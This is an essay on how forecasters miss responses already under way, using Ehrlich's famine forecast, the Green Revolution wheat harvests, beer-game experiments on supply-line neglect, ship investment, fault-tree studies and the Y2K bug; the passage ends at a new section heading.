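# How forecasters miss countervailing developments that are already in progress

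## What it means to miss a response already in progress

Many forecasts extend a trend into the future. They go wrong when something already under way is about to change the trend, such as a vaccine in its last trial, a law with a fixed starting date or a crop that farmers have just begun to plant. A *countervailing development* is anything that moves the outcome away from the trend. A *response in progress* is a countervailing development that has begun by the date of the forecast but has not yet had its full effect. A forecaster can have every past figure right and still miss it. People who forecast the progress or dangers of artificial intelligence also run this risk, because developers, defenders and governments keep working after the forecaster's data end.

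The famine forecasts of the 1960s are the usual example, and a useful one because we have figures for harvests, planted areas and deaths.

### The famine forecast of 1968

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made the best known of these forecasts in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The prologue begins with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich wrote that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, and that no crash programme begun in 1968 could stop it.

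The trend behind this was real. According to Ehrlich, food production in the poor countries kept up with population until about 1958 and then fell behind. Harvests failed in 1965 and 1966. In 1966 the average person on Earth had 2 percent less to eat, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India. India had well over 500 million people and was adding 14 to 18 million a year.

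Ehrlich relied on two experts for his forecast about India. Raymond Ewell expected India to have 200 million more people by 1980 and could not see how it would feed them by then, though he thought it might by 1990 or 2000. Louis Bean had studied eighteen years of Indian grain harvests and concluded that the current 93 to 95 million tons was a maximum. He put the odds at two to one that production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. Ehrlich wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would occur possibly in the early 1970s and certainly in the early 1980s.

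### What was already under way

The wheat that upset this forecast came from Mexico. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder, had worked there since the 1940s on a joint programme of the Mexican government and the Rockefeller Foundation. Borlaug (1970) reported in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, that in 1943 Mexico imported more than half its wheat and harvested about 750 kilograms per hectare. By 1956 it grew all the wheat it needed.

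The breeders then found that well-fertilised wheat grew so tall and heavy that it fell over at around 4.5 tons per hectare. From 1954 they crossed their best lines with Norin 10, a very short Japanese wheat, and the dwarf varieties that reached Mexican farmers in 1961 could yield up to nine tons under ideal conditions. These varieties also grew well in an unusually wide range of places, partly because the breeders had grown two generations a year to save time. They grew one near sea level as the days shortened and the other at 2,500 metres as the days lengthened, and the lines that survived both did not depend on day length.

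Indian and Pakistani scientists began testing the dwarf wheats in 1963. In 1965, Pakistan imported 350 tons of seed and India imported 250 tons for farm trials. India bought 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug estimated that buying seed on this scale, instead of multiplying a small stock at home, saved three to five years.

High-yielding rice came a little later. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, crossed a tall variety of Indonesian origin with a short one from Taiwan and had IR8 by 1966. IR8 stood upright under heavy fertiliser and ripened early enough for two or sometimes three crops a year. William Gaud, the head of the US Agency for International Development, gave the whole development its name in a speech on 8 March 1968. *The Green Revolution* (Gaud, 1968) reports that IR8 yielded four to six times as much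 per planting as most traditional rice under favourable conditions. IR8 also cost four times as much to grow.

Gaud also said that farmers were planting the improved varieties on an estimated 16 million acres of Asia that year, and he thought 30 to 35 million possible the next. He reported that farmers in Pakistan had harvested 600,000 acres of the new wheat in May 1967 and would harvest about 3.5 million in the spring of 1968. Ehrlich was still writing in April 1968, so this crop was close to harvest as his book went to press.

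These are the wheat harvests that Borlaug reported for the two countries, in millions of tons:

| Harvest | India | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1965, the record before the new wheat | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| 1968 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| 1969 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| 1970 | 20.0 | 8.4 |

(The Indian crop scientist M. S. Swaminathan, in *The Green Revolution*, put the 1968 Indian harvest slightly higher, at over 17 million tons.) In five years Indian wheat production rose by 63 percent and Pakistani production by 83 percent. By the 1969–70 season the Mexican varieties and their descendants covered 55 percent of Pakistan's wheat land and 35 percent of India's. West Pakistan became self-sufficient in wheat in 1968, two years earlier than even Borlaug and his colleagues, who were carrying out the response, had expected.

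Wheat alone would not have kept pace with India's population growth. Between 1968 and 1970 it added 3.5 million tons to a total grain harvest of about 94 million, a little under 4 percent, while the population grew by roughly 4 to 6 percent. If every other crop had stood still, the total would have just passed the top of Bean's range, but there would have been slightly less grain per person. Rice, irrigation and fertiliser had to supply the rest. Government also did a good deal. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* lists guaranteed minimum prices for farmers, subsidies for fertiliser and irrigation, and public grain stocks from which the state sold cheap food to the poor. Even so, starvation on Ehrlich's scale would have required a much larger shortfall, and by 1974 India was self-sufficient in grain, according to the economics site Econlib.

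Famines struck India, Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa in the 1970s. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites the economist Stephen Devereux's count of four to five million deaths over the decade, most due to war. Even if Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" meant only two hundred million, his forecast was at least forty times too high. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda attributes about 100,000 excess deaths to the 1972–73 drought in India, the country Ehrlich had treated as the clearest case.

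Population growth was also starting to slow. The world growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent. Ehrlich dismissed early signs of this, comparing people who greeted each dip in the birth rate to someone who sees the temperature rise from five below zero on December 21 to three below on December 22 and announces spring. That was a fair point about noisy data in 1968. Even a real slowdown mattered little for a forecast about the 1970s, because a small drop in the growth rate takes decades to change the number of people to feed. India grew from 548 million people in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, not far from what Ewell had expected. So the population half of the forecast held up reasonably well over the decade, and nearly all the error was in the food half.

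### Heard of, and discounted

A forecaster can miss a response by not knowing about it or by giving it too little weight. A wider search is enough to fix the first mistake, but fixing the second requires estimating how much the response will deliver and when.

Ehrlich knew about the new wheat and rice. He mentioned them early in the book as "hopeful signs", and later called the high-yielding grains the current programme with the highest potential for reducing the coming famines. He wrote that they could at least double yields under proper growing conditions. He even gave the same acreage figure as Gaud, quoting Lester Brown, an American agricultural official, for an estimated 16 million acres in the 1967–68 crop year and a possible doubling the next.

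Ehrlich then listed reasons for doubt. Most came from Brown, who was enthusiastic about the new seeds but careful about their limits. Suitable irrigated land was scarce, farmers lacked credit for fertiliser, and prices might fall as output rose. The plant pathologist William Paddock added that nobody knew which diseases would attack crops that India had tested so briefly. Ehrlich himself objected that more food could only postpone the crisis if population kept growing.

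Several of these doubts were sound. Borlaug conceded in 1970 that the great increases had so far come on irrigated land, and that IR8 had done poorly in the monsoon regions of India and East Pakistan. The warning about prices was also partly right. Evenson and Gollin's *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* reviewed four decades of crop breeding for poor countries. It found that cheaper food generally helped consumers, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices.

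Doubts about irrigation and disease also weakened as the response went on. Dwarf wheat earned farmers enough to pay for wells, so scarce irrigation was not the fixed limit it had seemed in 1968. A farmer who grew the wheat with the recommended methods earned about $162 a hectare, against $37 with local varieties. Borlaug estimated that Indian farmers sank 70,000 private tube-wells in the 1969–70 season alone, enough to water another 1.4 million hectares. He also maintained that the imported wheats resisted more diseases than the local ones they replaced, though he thought disease was still a danger.

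Ehrlich never estimated how much irrigation, credit and pests might each reduce the expected gain. Instead, he argued that it would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the new varieties "accomplish their revolution". This rule gives a response no weight until it has finished, however many acres farmers have already planted. It might be defensible as advice on how much grain to store, but Ehrlich used it to predict what would happen.

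Pakistan's 1968 wheat harvest shows how much an actual estimate would have helped. In the passage Ehrlich quoted, Brown expected the harvest to beat the previous record by some 10 percent, which would have meant about 5.1 million tons. Gaud expected 7.5 to 8 million. The harvest was 6.7 million tons, 46 percent above the record, so the average of their two forecasts would have been close.

Ehrlich also considered too narrow a range of outcomes. He wrote that if the optimists were correct, the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades, and he had no case in which things improved. The share of the world's people who go hungry later fell from about one in four to about one in ten, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization figures reported by Smithsonian magazine.

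Food experts' views changed faster than Ehrlich's. When 1,200 experts met in The Hague in 1970 for the second World Food Congress, Time reported that famine forecasts had become rare and that the delegates were worrying more about the problems of plenty.

### Ehrlich's later defence

Ehrlich kept defending the book for decades. He told Smithsonian magazine that he had offered "scenarios", and that critics wrongly quoted them as predictions. This is true of one chapter, in which he imagined three histories of the 1970s and 1980s, including a nuclear war and a plague in Egypt, and told readers to treat them as possibilities. But he made outright predictions in the prologue and elsewhere in the book, where he wrote that "there will be famines". In 1970 he told CBS News that "the end" would come within the next fifteen years.

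Ehrlich's claim that hunger had not gone away was better supported. A historian who partially defended the book in The Conversation noted that about 8,500 young children were still dying of malnutrition every day. That is about 3.1 million a year, not far below the 3.5 million starvation deaths, mostly of children, that Ehrlich had expected for 1968. The world's population more than doubled in between, so the rate fell by more than half, but the number of deaths may not have changed much. Anyone who quotes only famine deaths leaves out these deaths from malnutrition. But Ehrlich had forecast a steep rise in the death rate, so his forecast was still wrong.

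Ehrlich also warned that the new farming's heavy pesticide use would damage the environment and breed resistant pests, and scientists still raise versions of that concern. The Breakthrough Institute, which is critical of Ehrlich, agrees that intensive use of fertiliser and groundwater put long-term strain on India's land, and that dry and poor regions lagged behind. Mantell (2003), reporting on Evenson and Gollin's study, notes that farmers in sub-Saharan Africa did particularly badly. Evenson and Gollin doubted that any clear alternative would have fed the same number of people with less environmental damage.

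The farm policy group IATP disputes that last argument. It denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of the fall in hunger, and complains that "it's hard to imagine how else" is very weak evidence. The complaint about the evidence is fair, but better evidence has appeared since. *Two blades of grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) uses the fact that new varieties became available at different times for different crops, and so helped some countries earlier and more than others. It estimates that high-yielding varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. It is harder to say how much of the fall in hunger to credit to these varieties and how much to rising incomes and public policy, but a forecaster in 1968 needed to know only that food supply was about to rise.

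Ehrlich saw the decades since his 1968 forecast as a temporary reprieve and still thought a rise in the death rate was the more likely outcome. That prediction can't be refuted because it has no date, but the 1968 forecast gave one and can be checked against what happened.

In the book's final chapter, Ehrlich used an argument that people who sound alarms often use. He compared his position to Pascal's wager: if he was right, acting would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and housed. But some of the actions he recommended would have done harm if he was wrong. He endorsed a triage scheme for hungry countries, whose inventors thought India should probably get no more food. He also wanted the United States to press India to sterilise every man with three or more children. In the mid-1970s, India's government carried out more than eight million sterilisations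 in a single year, many of them under threat of losing rations, pay or housing. Ehrlich did not call for that brutality, and he was one of many people giving such warnings, but governments and foundations acted on the belief that the food would run out even after wheat harvests had risen.

### Three kinds of response

The word "response" covers developments at quite different stages, and a forecaster has to treat them differently.

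Some are *already working*. Their effect is in the figures from which the forecaster draws the trend. American grain shipments to India were of this kind in 1968, and so was Mexico's self-sufficiency in wheat. Extrapolation carries such things forward automatically. Adding them again would count them twice, and the only question is whether they will last. (Ehrlich thought, with some reason, that the American shipments would not.)

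A response *in progress* has left little or no trace in the trend. Bean's eighteen years of Indian harvests included almost no dwarf wheat, so no curve fitted to those years would have predicted the coming increase. The evidence for it was in seed orders, acres sown, fertiliser contracts and results from test plots. Most of this evidence was public by the spring of 1968, and much of what it showed was hard to reverse, such as the import of eighteen thousand tons of seed from Mexico.

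An *induced* response is one that the danger itself, or somebody's warning about it, will set off later. The forecaster has no acres to count and must judge how people will behave, so the estimate is bound to be less precise.

Whether a response is induced or already in progress depends on the date of the forecast. In 1966–67, after two years of drought and under pressure from American lenders, the Indian government raised its budget for agriculture by more than a third. For someone forecasting in 1964, this would have been an induced response that was hard to foresee, but it was already in progress when Ehrlich made his forecast, and he could have looked it up. His mistake was therefore less excusable, and easier to avoid, than failing to guess how a frightened government would act.

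### Forecasts, warnings and sleepwalk bias

A *forecast*, in the strict sense, is what the speaker would bet will happen, taking into account everything, including what people will do about it. A *warning* is a statement of what will happen if nobody acts. A warning can be correct even if the disaster never comes, and it is a mistake to count such a warning as a failed forecast.

Readers often can't tell from the wording whether a text is a forecast or a warning. In Ehrlich's book they can in places. The prologue rules out rescue by any new programme, so what it says about the 1970s is a forecast, and it was wrong. Much of the rest reads as a warning, including the sample letters to senators and clergymen in the appendix. Ehrlich wrote the book in a hurry, hoping to influence the 1968 presidential election.

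The philosopher Stefan Schubert proposed in 2016 that people who predict disasters regularly underestimate how much others will do to avoid them, as if everyone would sleepwalk into disaster. He called this *sleepwalk bias*. His examples included Marx's forecast that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution and the alarm over computer dates in the year 2000.

One of the two causes Schubert suggested is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than reasoning about how people will act to stop it. Psychologists have studied related errors in experiments since the 1980s, but Schubert offered this explanation as plausible and did not test it.

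The other cause is that people mix warnings with forecasts. The warning "if nobody acts, there will be a disaster" moves few people, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, so someone who wants action has a reason to predict disaster even when a conditional warning would be more accurate. If the prediction works, it becomes a *self-defeating forecast*, one that proves false because people acted on it. In practice, Schubert thought, speakers switch between warning and forecasting without noticing. The resulting statements are too pessimistic when taken as forecasts.

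Ehrlich's case fits this account only in part. The first cause does not describe him well, since he spent a whole chapter on what people were doing about food and population. His mistake was to give the wheat too little weight. The second cause fits better, because he was campaigning and planning for the worst suited the campaign. His forecast did not defeat itself, since *The Population Bomb* went on sale too late to affect the 1968 harvests, after Pakistan's farmers had sown their 3.5 million acres. Earlier warnings may have helped, such as the Indian government's own prediction in 1959 that food would fall seriously short of population by 1965–66.

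Schubert cautioned that sleepwalk bias, if it exists, is only one reason to lower an estimate of the risk of disaster, and that other reasons may outweigh it, so the estimate could still be too low. Schubert also acknowledged that people sometimes fail to avert foreseeable disasters. They are more likely to fail when they cannot see the danger in time or can do little about it. Schubert guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between these cases and easier ones, and so expect too much inaction on average but too little in some instances. An optimistic forecast can also defeat itself by leading people to stop acting, just as a pessimistic one can by prompting them to act.

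The idea of sleepwalk bias deserves stronger evidence than it has. Schubert argued from a handful of disasters that did not happen, but it is just as easy to list disasters that did. Readers objected that only a representative sample of past warnings could show which way people err. Until someone assembles one, forecasters have a reason to look for responses but no basis for deciding how much to lower their estimates.

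## Why forecasters overlook responses in progress

Direct evidence on how forecasters treat responses in progress is scarce. Researchers have measured a similar error in people who order stock, many of whom keep ordering as if the goods already on the way did not exist.

### The beer distribution game

In the beer distribution game, four players run a beer supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week a player receives beer from the next player up the chain, fills orders from below, and decides how much to order. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case of unfilled orders costs a dollar a week. An order takes at least four weeks to arrive (three at the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. The players may not talk to each other.

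Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analysed 11 of these games, with 44 players who ranged from MIT undergraduates to senior executives of a computer firm. Each player began with 12 cases in stock. Only the retailers could see customers' orders, which were four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then until play stopped after about 36 weeks.

That single step set off large swings. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Backlogs were worst between weeks 20 and 25, and about five weeks later most players had far too much beer. The average team ran up costs of $2,028, compared with $204 for Sterman's benchmark, a simple ordering rule using the same limited information. These results may understate how badly players did, because Sterman discarded games with too many bookkeeping errors, and those tended to be slightly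 worse.

Sterman explained the swings with a rule for how people order:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × supply line)

The order cannot be negative. Expected demand is a running average of incoming orders. The *supply line* is everything the player has ordered but not yet received. S′ is a target that combines the player's desired stock and desired supply line. Alpha (α) is the fraction of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week.

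Beta (β) is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with a beta of 1 gives a case on order the same weight as a case in stock, while one with a beta of 0 ignores an order until it arrives. Sterman compared the second player to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet.

An example shows how much beta matters. Suppose a shop sells four cases a week, aims to keep 12 in stock, and receives each order three weeks after placing it. Then an accident destroys all the stock. The shopkeeper tries to make up the full shortfall at once, so alpha is 1. The table shows the stock after each week's delivery and sales, and the order the shopkeeper then places.

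| Week | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 0 | Stock, β = 0.34 | Order, β = 0.34 | Stock, β = 1 | Order, β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 7 | 36 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 12 | 4 |

With a beta of 1, the shopkeeper orders the missing 12 cases once, on top of the usual four, and the shortage ends in week 4. With a beta of 0, the shopkeeper orders the missing 12 cases again in weeks 2 and 3 because the shelf is still empty. Stock climbs to three times the target. The shopkeeper then orders nothing for eight weeks, and by week 15 the stock has fallen to four cases, even though customers have bought four cases a week throughout.

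In week 3 all three shelves look the same. Anyone who predicted the stock from the shelf alone would expect the shortage to last, even in the shop with 48 cases on order. A forecaster who extends a trend and leaves out responses in progress makes the same mistake.

Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders separately, and on average it explained 71 percent of the variation in those orders. Beta, the fraction of the supply line that a player took into account, averaged 0.34. Only five players had a beta above two thirds. For nine of the 40 players whose beta Sterman could estimate, the best estimate was zero.

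Two of the factory players show the difference this makes. The factory player on the Grizzly team had a beta of zero. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player raised production from 4 to 50, and later had 69 unwanted cases in stock. The factory player on the Suds team had a beta of about 1. This player's task was harder because the distributor's orders reached 50 cases. The player still cut production before the backlog peaked, because enough beer was already on the way, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

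After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had been buying. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. They blamed the customers for their losses, and many thought they needed better forecasts of demand. Some refused to believe the real figures. Sterman answered that even a perfect forecast of demand would not have stopped a player who ignored the supply line from over-ordering. Forecasters may misread their own errors in the same way. If the predicted famine doesn't come, they can easily attribute that to good luck or an unforeseeable breakthrough, and then nobody checks whether the seed was already on order.

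### Known demand, visible stock and practice

Sterman's players did not know what customers would buy, so some of their over-ordering may have been prudent. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ruled out this explanation. (The *bullwhip effect* is the tendency of orders to vary more the further up the supply chain they are placed.) The researchers told 44 business students that customers would buy between zero and eight cases each week, with each number equally likely, and left this written on the board during play.

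The students still neglected the supply line. On average, players cut their orders by 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for each extra case on order. A player who weighted both equally would have made equal cuts, so these figures imply a beta of roughly one eighth. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than their stock. Croson and Donohue found much the same in a less formal session with 20 members of a professional logistics association, many of whom already knew the game.

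In a second experiment, another 44 students could see a chart of the stock held by every member of their chain. Orders swung less, mainly at the distributor and the factory, but 42 of the 44 still underweighted the supply line. Croson and Donohue had expected the chart to correct this, since it showed players when their supplier was about to run short.

Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the game even easier. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, and a quiz confirmed that every player knew this. The chain started in balance, so a team that ordered four cases every week would have had no costs. None of the ten teams did this. Even after the researchers excluded the two most extreme teams, factory orders peaked at 215 cases on average, and the median beta was 0.08.

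Players' written comments afterwards suggest another reason for ignoring outstanding orders. Some had realised that four cases was the right order but did not trust their teammates to see it, so they ordered a little extra as protection, which was enough to start the swings. The researchers therefore announced the best rule to everyone, including the instruction to count outstanding orders. In a further experiment, they also gave each player three computer partners that followed the rule perfectly. Orders became much steadier, but the median beta rose only to 0.10 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. The 0.14 slightly understates how well the players did. It excludes those who ordered four cases every week (apparently eight of 35), because beta cannot be estimated from their orders.

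Distrust is sometimes a good reason to discount a response. A forecaster who doubts that a ministry will deliver its irrigation scheme should count less than the whole scheme. But distrust explains at most part of the neglect, because most players still neglected the supply line when their partners could not fail.

Practice helps more. In Fu and Gonzalez's *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, 20 people each played the distributor 20 times, making 1,040 ordering decisions, while computers played the other roles. Demand rose and fell during each round, but the timing varied, so players could not simply memorise it. The average cost fell from 372 in the first round to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half the players thought aloud in those three rounds. They used information about the supply line about three times as often in the last round as in the first, and their remarks about what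 was coming next rose from almost none to about seven.

Fu and Gonzalez then gave 20 new players a screen that left out the other players' stocks and costs and showed only the information that mattered for the decision, including the supply line. Their costs in the first round were 218, compared with 372 for the earlier group, though by the twentieth round the two groups were doing about equally well. So removing information helped beginners, while Croson and Donohue's extra chart had barely reduced neglect of the supply line. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, but they suggest that the supply line probably has to appear next to the trend, with little else competing for attention, if people are to take it into account.

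Forecasters of famines or new technologies can't practise like this. Fu and Gonzalez's players saw the results of 52 simulated weeks of decisions within minutes and then played again, whereas someone who makes twenty-year forecasts may see the outcomes of only two in a career.

### Shipowners and their rivals' orders

Students playing for a few dollars might be careless in ways that a shipping company would not be. We can test this by looking at dry bulk shipping, the carriage of cargoes such as grain, coal and iron ore. When demand rises, freight rates jump because the existing fleet has to carry everything until new ships arrive, which takes roughly two to four years. High rates prompt owners to order ships, and rates fall when those ships arrive together. To predict what a ship will earn, an owner must therefore estimate how many ships everyone else has ordered or is about to order.

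In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) found that shipowners are bad at accounting for responses already in progress. When ships were earning a lot, second-hand ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, but the returns that followed were low. Buyers were paying as if the good years would last much longer than they did.

Low returns after a boom can have causes other than neglect of rivals' building. Owners may overestimate the boom in demand, or knowingly accept lower returns when business feels safe. Greenwood and Hanson built a model in which owners could make two mistakes, expecting a jump in demand to last too long and underestimating how much rivals would build. The model matched the record of prices, orders and returns only when it included both. In their estimates, owners underestimated their rivals' building but did not ignore it entirely.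 Even modest errors of this kind produced very large swings in prices and investment, because every owner makes the same error at the same time.

This evidence is more telling than the beer game in one respect. Owners can look up most of the supply line in the figures shipbrokers publish for ships on order, and they stake large sums on getting it right. The finding also covers orders that rivals have not yet placed, which are an induced response and don't appear in those figures.

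Investors may not neglect competitors in all kinds of shipping. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis at Copenhagen Business School, examined similar questions for container ships. It confirmed that investors overestimate how long high earnings will last, but found no statistically significant evidence that they neglect competitors. The sample may have been too small to show the effect, but the result is still a reason not to treat the neglect of competitors as a general rule of investment.

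Overrating a trend and overlooking a response to it both lead forecasters to extend the trend too far, but the two mistakes need different corrections. A forecaster who overrates the trend should look more closely at its history, for instance at how often two bad harvests in a row led to a third. Doing so will not help a forecaster who has overlooked the response.

### From ordering stock to forecasting

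The people in these studies were players ordering beer and shipowners buying ships. None of them was making a long-range forecast of a danger. People who forecast famines, epidemics or the effects of AI may neglect responses in progress for the same reasons, but that is an inference, and there are arguments for and against it.

Players in a game with simple rules neglected orders that they had placed themselves a week or two before, so it should be even easier to overlook work that strangers are doing in another country. Quite different groups also showed this neglect, and it persisted after most attempts to remove its possible causes.

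One reason to doubt that the game applies to forecasters is that they have months to look things up, while the players had to decide on the spot. Beta also describes players' orders rather than their beliefs. A player who knew the beer was coming might have ordered more anyway for fear of running out, and would have had a low beta without making any error of prediction.

The right weight also differs. Players should count everything they have ordered because nearly all of it eventually arrives, but real responses can fail or never arrive. Sterman mentions the American nuclear industry of the 1970s as an extreme case in which cancellations could exceed new orders. Anyone who had counted every reactor on order as a future power station would have been badly wrong. A forecaster should count what a response is likely to deliver by the date in question, which may be much less than its sponsors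 announced.

With that correction, beta could be measured in forecasts. Suppose the trend points to 100,000 deaths from a disease in a future year, and programmes already under way can be expected to prevent 40,000 of them. A forecaster who subtracts all 40,000 and predicts 60,000 deaths has a beta of 1, and one who subtracts none and predicts 100,000 has a beta of 0. A forecaster who overlooked as much as Sterman's average player would predict about 86,000.

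An experimenter could show many people the same trend, vary the size of the programme at random, and measure how much their forecasts change. The experimenter should pay participants for accuracy, so that they have no reason to skew their forecasts out of fear of a shortage.

A second test would use old forecasts and cover professional forecasters. There are dated records of orders for power stations, ships and vaccine doses. A researcher could collect past forecasts of these quantities and check whether the deliveries expected at the time of each forecast predict its error. Expected deliveries would not predict the error if forecasters had counted them properly. If the forecasts turned out too low whenever many orders were outstanding, forecasters had neglected those orders.

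### Knowledge held by another profession

Sterman argued that real managers remember their own orders but know little about their competitors' orders, which are also part of the market's supply line. He noted that many of the least stable markets, such as farm commodities, commercial construction and electronic components, combine long delays with poor knowledge of other people's plans. He offered this as a hypothesis that needed further testing.

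The people who study a danger are usually not the people who know about the response to it, which may be scattered across laboratories, suppliers and ministries. An epidemiologist may know precisely how fast a virus spreads without knowing that a factory has begun to fill vials of vaccine. The resulting forecast has recent, exact figures for the danger but only a vague paragraph on countermeasures, often with sources several years older.

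This cause is plausible but has less evidence behind it than neglect of the supply line, because no experiment has isolated it. The limited evidence suggests that access to the knowledge is not enough to prevent the oversight. Croson and Donohue's players could see every stock in the chain, shipowners can read the order book, and Ehrlich had read the agricultural experts.

Forecasters who consult the other profession also pick up its bias. People who run a programme know its delivery dates better than anyone, but they have reasons to expect it to succeed. Gaud, whose agency was promoting the new seeds, expected too much of Pakistan's 1968 harvest. Forecasters should get quantities and dates from the people doing the work, but ask somebody else how often such programmes fail.

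### Possibilities left off the list

Many forecasts rest on a list of things that might happen. In experiments published in 1978 as *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested what people do when such a list is incomplete. Their fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, showed why a car might not start.

One group saw a diagram with six named causes of a car failing to start, such as a flat battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". They gave that last branch about 8 percent of the probability. Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three about 39 percent in total, so the second group should have put about 47 percent on "all other problems", but they put only 14 percent on it. Most of the missing probability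 went to the causes still shown. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow enough for the missing causes, although they knew them well.

A forecast can go wrong in the same way if it lists several routes to disaster and leaves "something prevents it" as a remainder. Readers give the remainder a few percent, even if it covers a dozen projects that would together get more if each were named. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches. So a scenario that describes the danger in ten vivid steps and the defences in one line will tend to make the danger look larger, regardless of its actual size.

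But this effect can also make disaster seem too unlikely, for example when a list has six promising defences and only one line for "ways they might fail". An analyst can only correct for it by listing both sides in similar detail. The experiment also differs from the use made of it here. A car usually has one fault, so the probabilities had to add up to 100 percent, whereas several defences can work at once and each may remove only part of the danger.

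### Rewards for alarm

Stock ordering and incomplete lists explain honest mistakes, but a forecaster can also deliberately leave out a known response because the forecast serves their purpose better without it. Schubert's account of sleepwalk bias includes one such motive, wanting to make people act.

There is good evidence that audiences reward bad news. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed trials in which the website Upworthy had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same story, using about 105,000 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. The effect per word is small, and a gloomy headline is not a forecast of disaster, but editors and writers who watch click-through rates will learn to favour negative wording.

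Weather forecasts show the effect on stated probabilities. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 percent of the time. Viewers mind getting unexpectedly wet much more than carrying an umbrella they did not need. These forecasters found out every day whether they had been right, so they had more practice than Fu and Gonzalez's players, but practice does not remove an error that forecasters benefit from making.

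The public can get an overly alarming picture even if no forecaster exaggerates. Suppose ten analysts honestly estimate the chance of a famine, and their answers range from 5 to 60 percent, mainly because some have counted the new seed and others have not. If newspapers quote only the two highest estimates, the public hears from the analysts who overlooked the seed. Famous predictions are therefore a poor guide to what experts believed at the time.

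Incentives can also lead forecasters to understate a problem, since ministers and companies often gain from reassuring people. Researchers can test whether people's public forecasts match their beliefs by also collecting anonymous forecasts from them and paying for accuracy. If the public figures are consistently higher than the anonymous ones, teaching forecasters about supply lines will not close the gap.

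## How common the error is, and when the opposite error occurs

Forecasters who overlook responses to a danger overestimate it and should lower their estimates. But if a forecaster has counted on responses that never arrive, the estimate is already too low, and lowering it would make the error worse. Both errors have well-known examples, so we need to know which is more common before correcting for either.

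### Why famous failures cannot settle the question

People still talk about the 1968 famine forecast because it failed. A forecast of disaster that comes true attracts less notice, because people focus on the disaster itself. Collections of ignored warnings are slanted the other way, towards disasters that happened. One reader of Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, for example, listed the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis.

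Even with a complete list of alarms, we couldn't tell false alarms from prevented disasters by their outcomes alone. Suppose experts raise 100 alarms. The disaster happens in 40 cases, people prevent it in 30, and there was never any danger in the other 30. No disaster follows 60 of the alarms, but only the 30 prevented disasters could be evidence that forecasters overlooked a response.

The year 2000 computer bug shows how hard it can be to tell this error from its opposite. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at around $300 billion, and Newsday puts the American share at about $100 billion. The date then passed with only minor problems.

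The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* observed that Russia, China and small African nations had spent little on preparing for Y2K and had few problems. This is weaker evidence against the alarm than it seems, partly because developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong, as the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out. Software companies had also released their patches worldwide, as The Conversation notes, so the repairs protected many people who had done nothing.

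The timing of failures is more informative. The consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would occur before 2000, as computers began to calculate with later dates. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that 1999 brought no serious incidents, and that sceptics therefore predicted a non-event even for organisations that had done little. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* adds that fewer embedded systems (chips built into machinery) were vulnerable than people had feared.

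The Y2K alarm was probably exaggerated for embedded chips. For the large business systems that programmers repaired, nobody knows how much damage the unrepaired versions would have done. Technicians could have found out by running unrepaired copies with the clock set forward, but only pooled results from many such tests would show how much of the $300 billion spent on repairs was necessary.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

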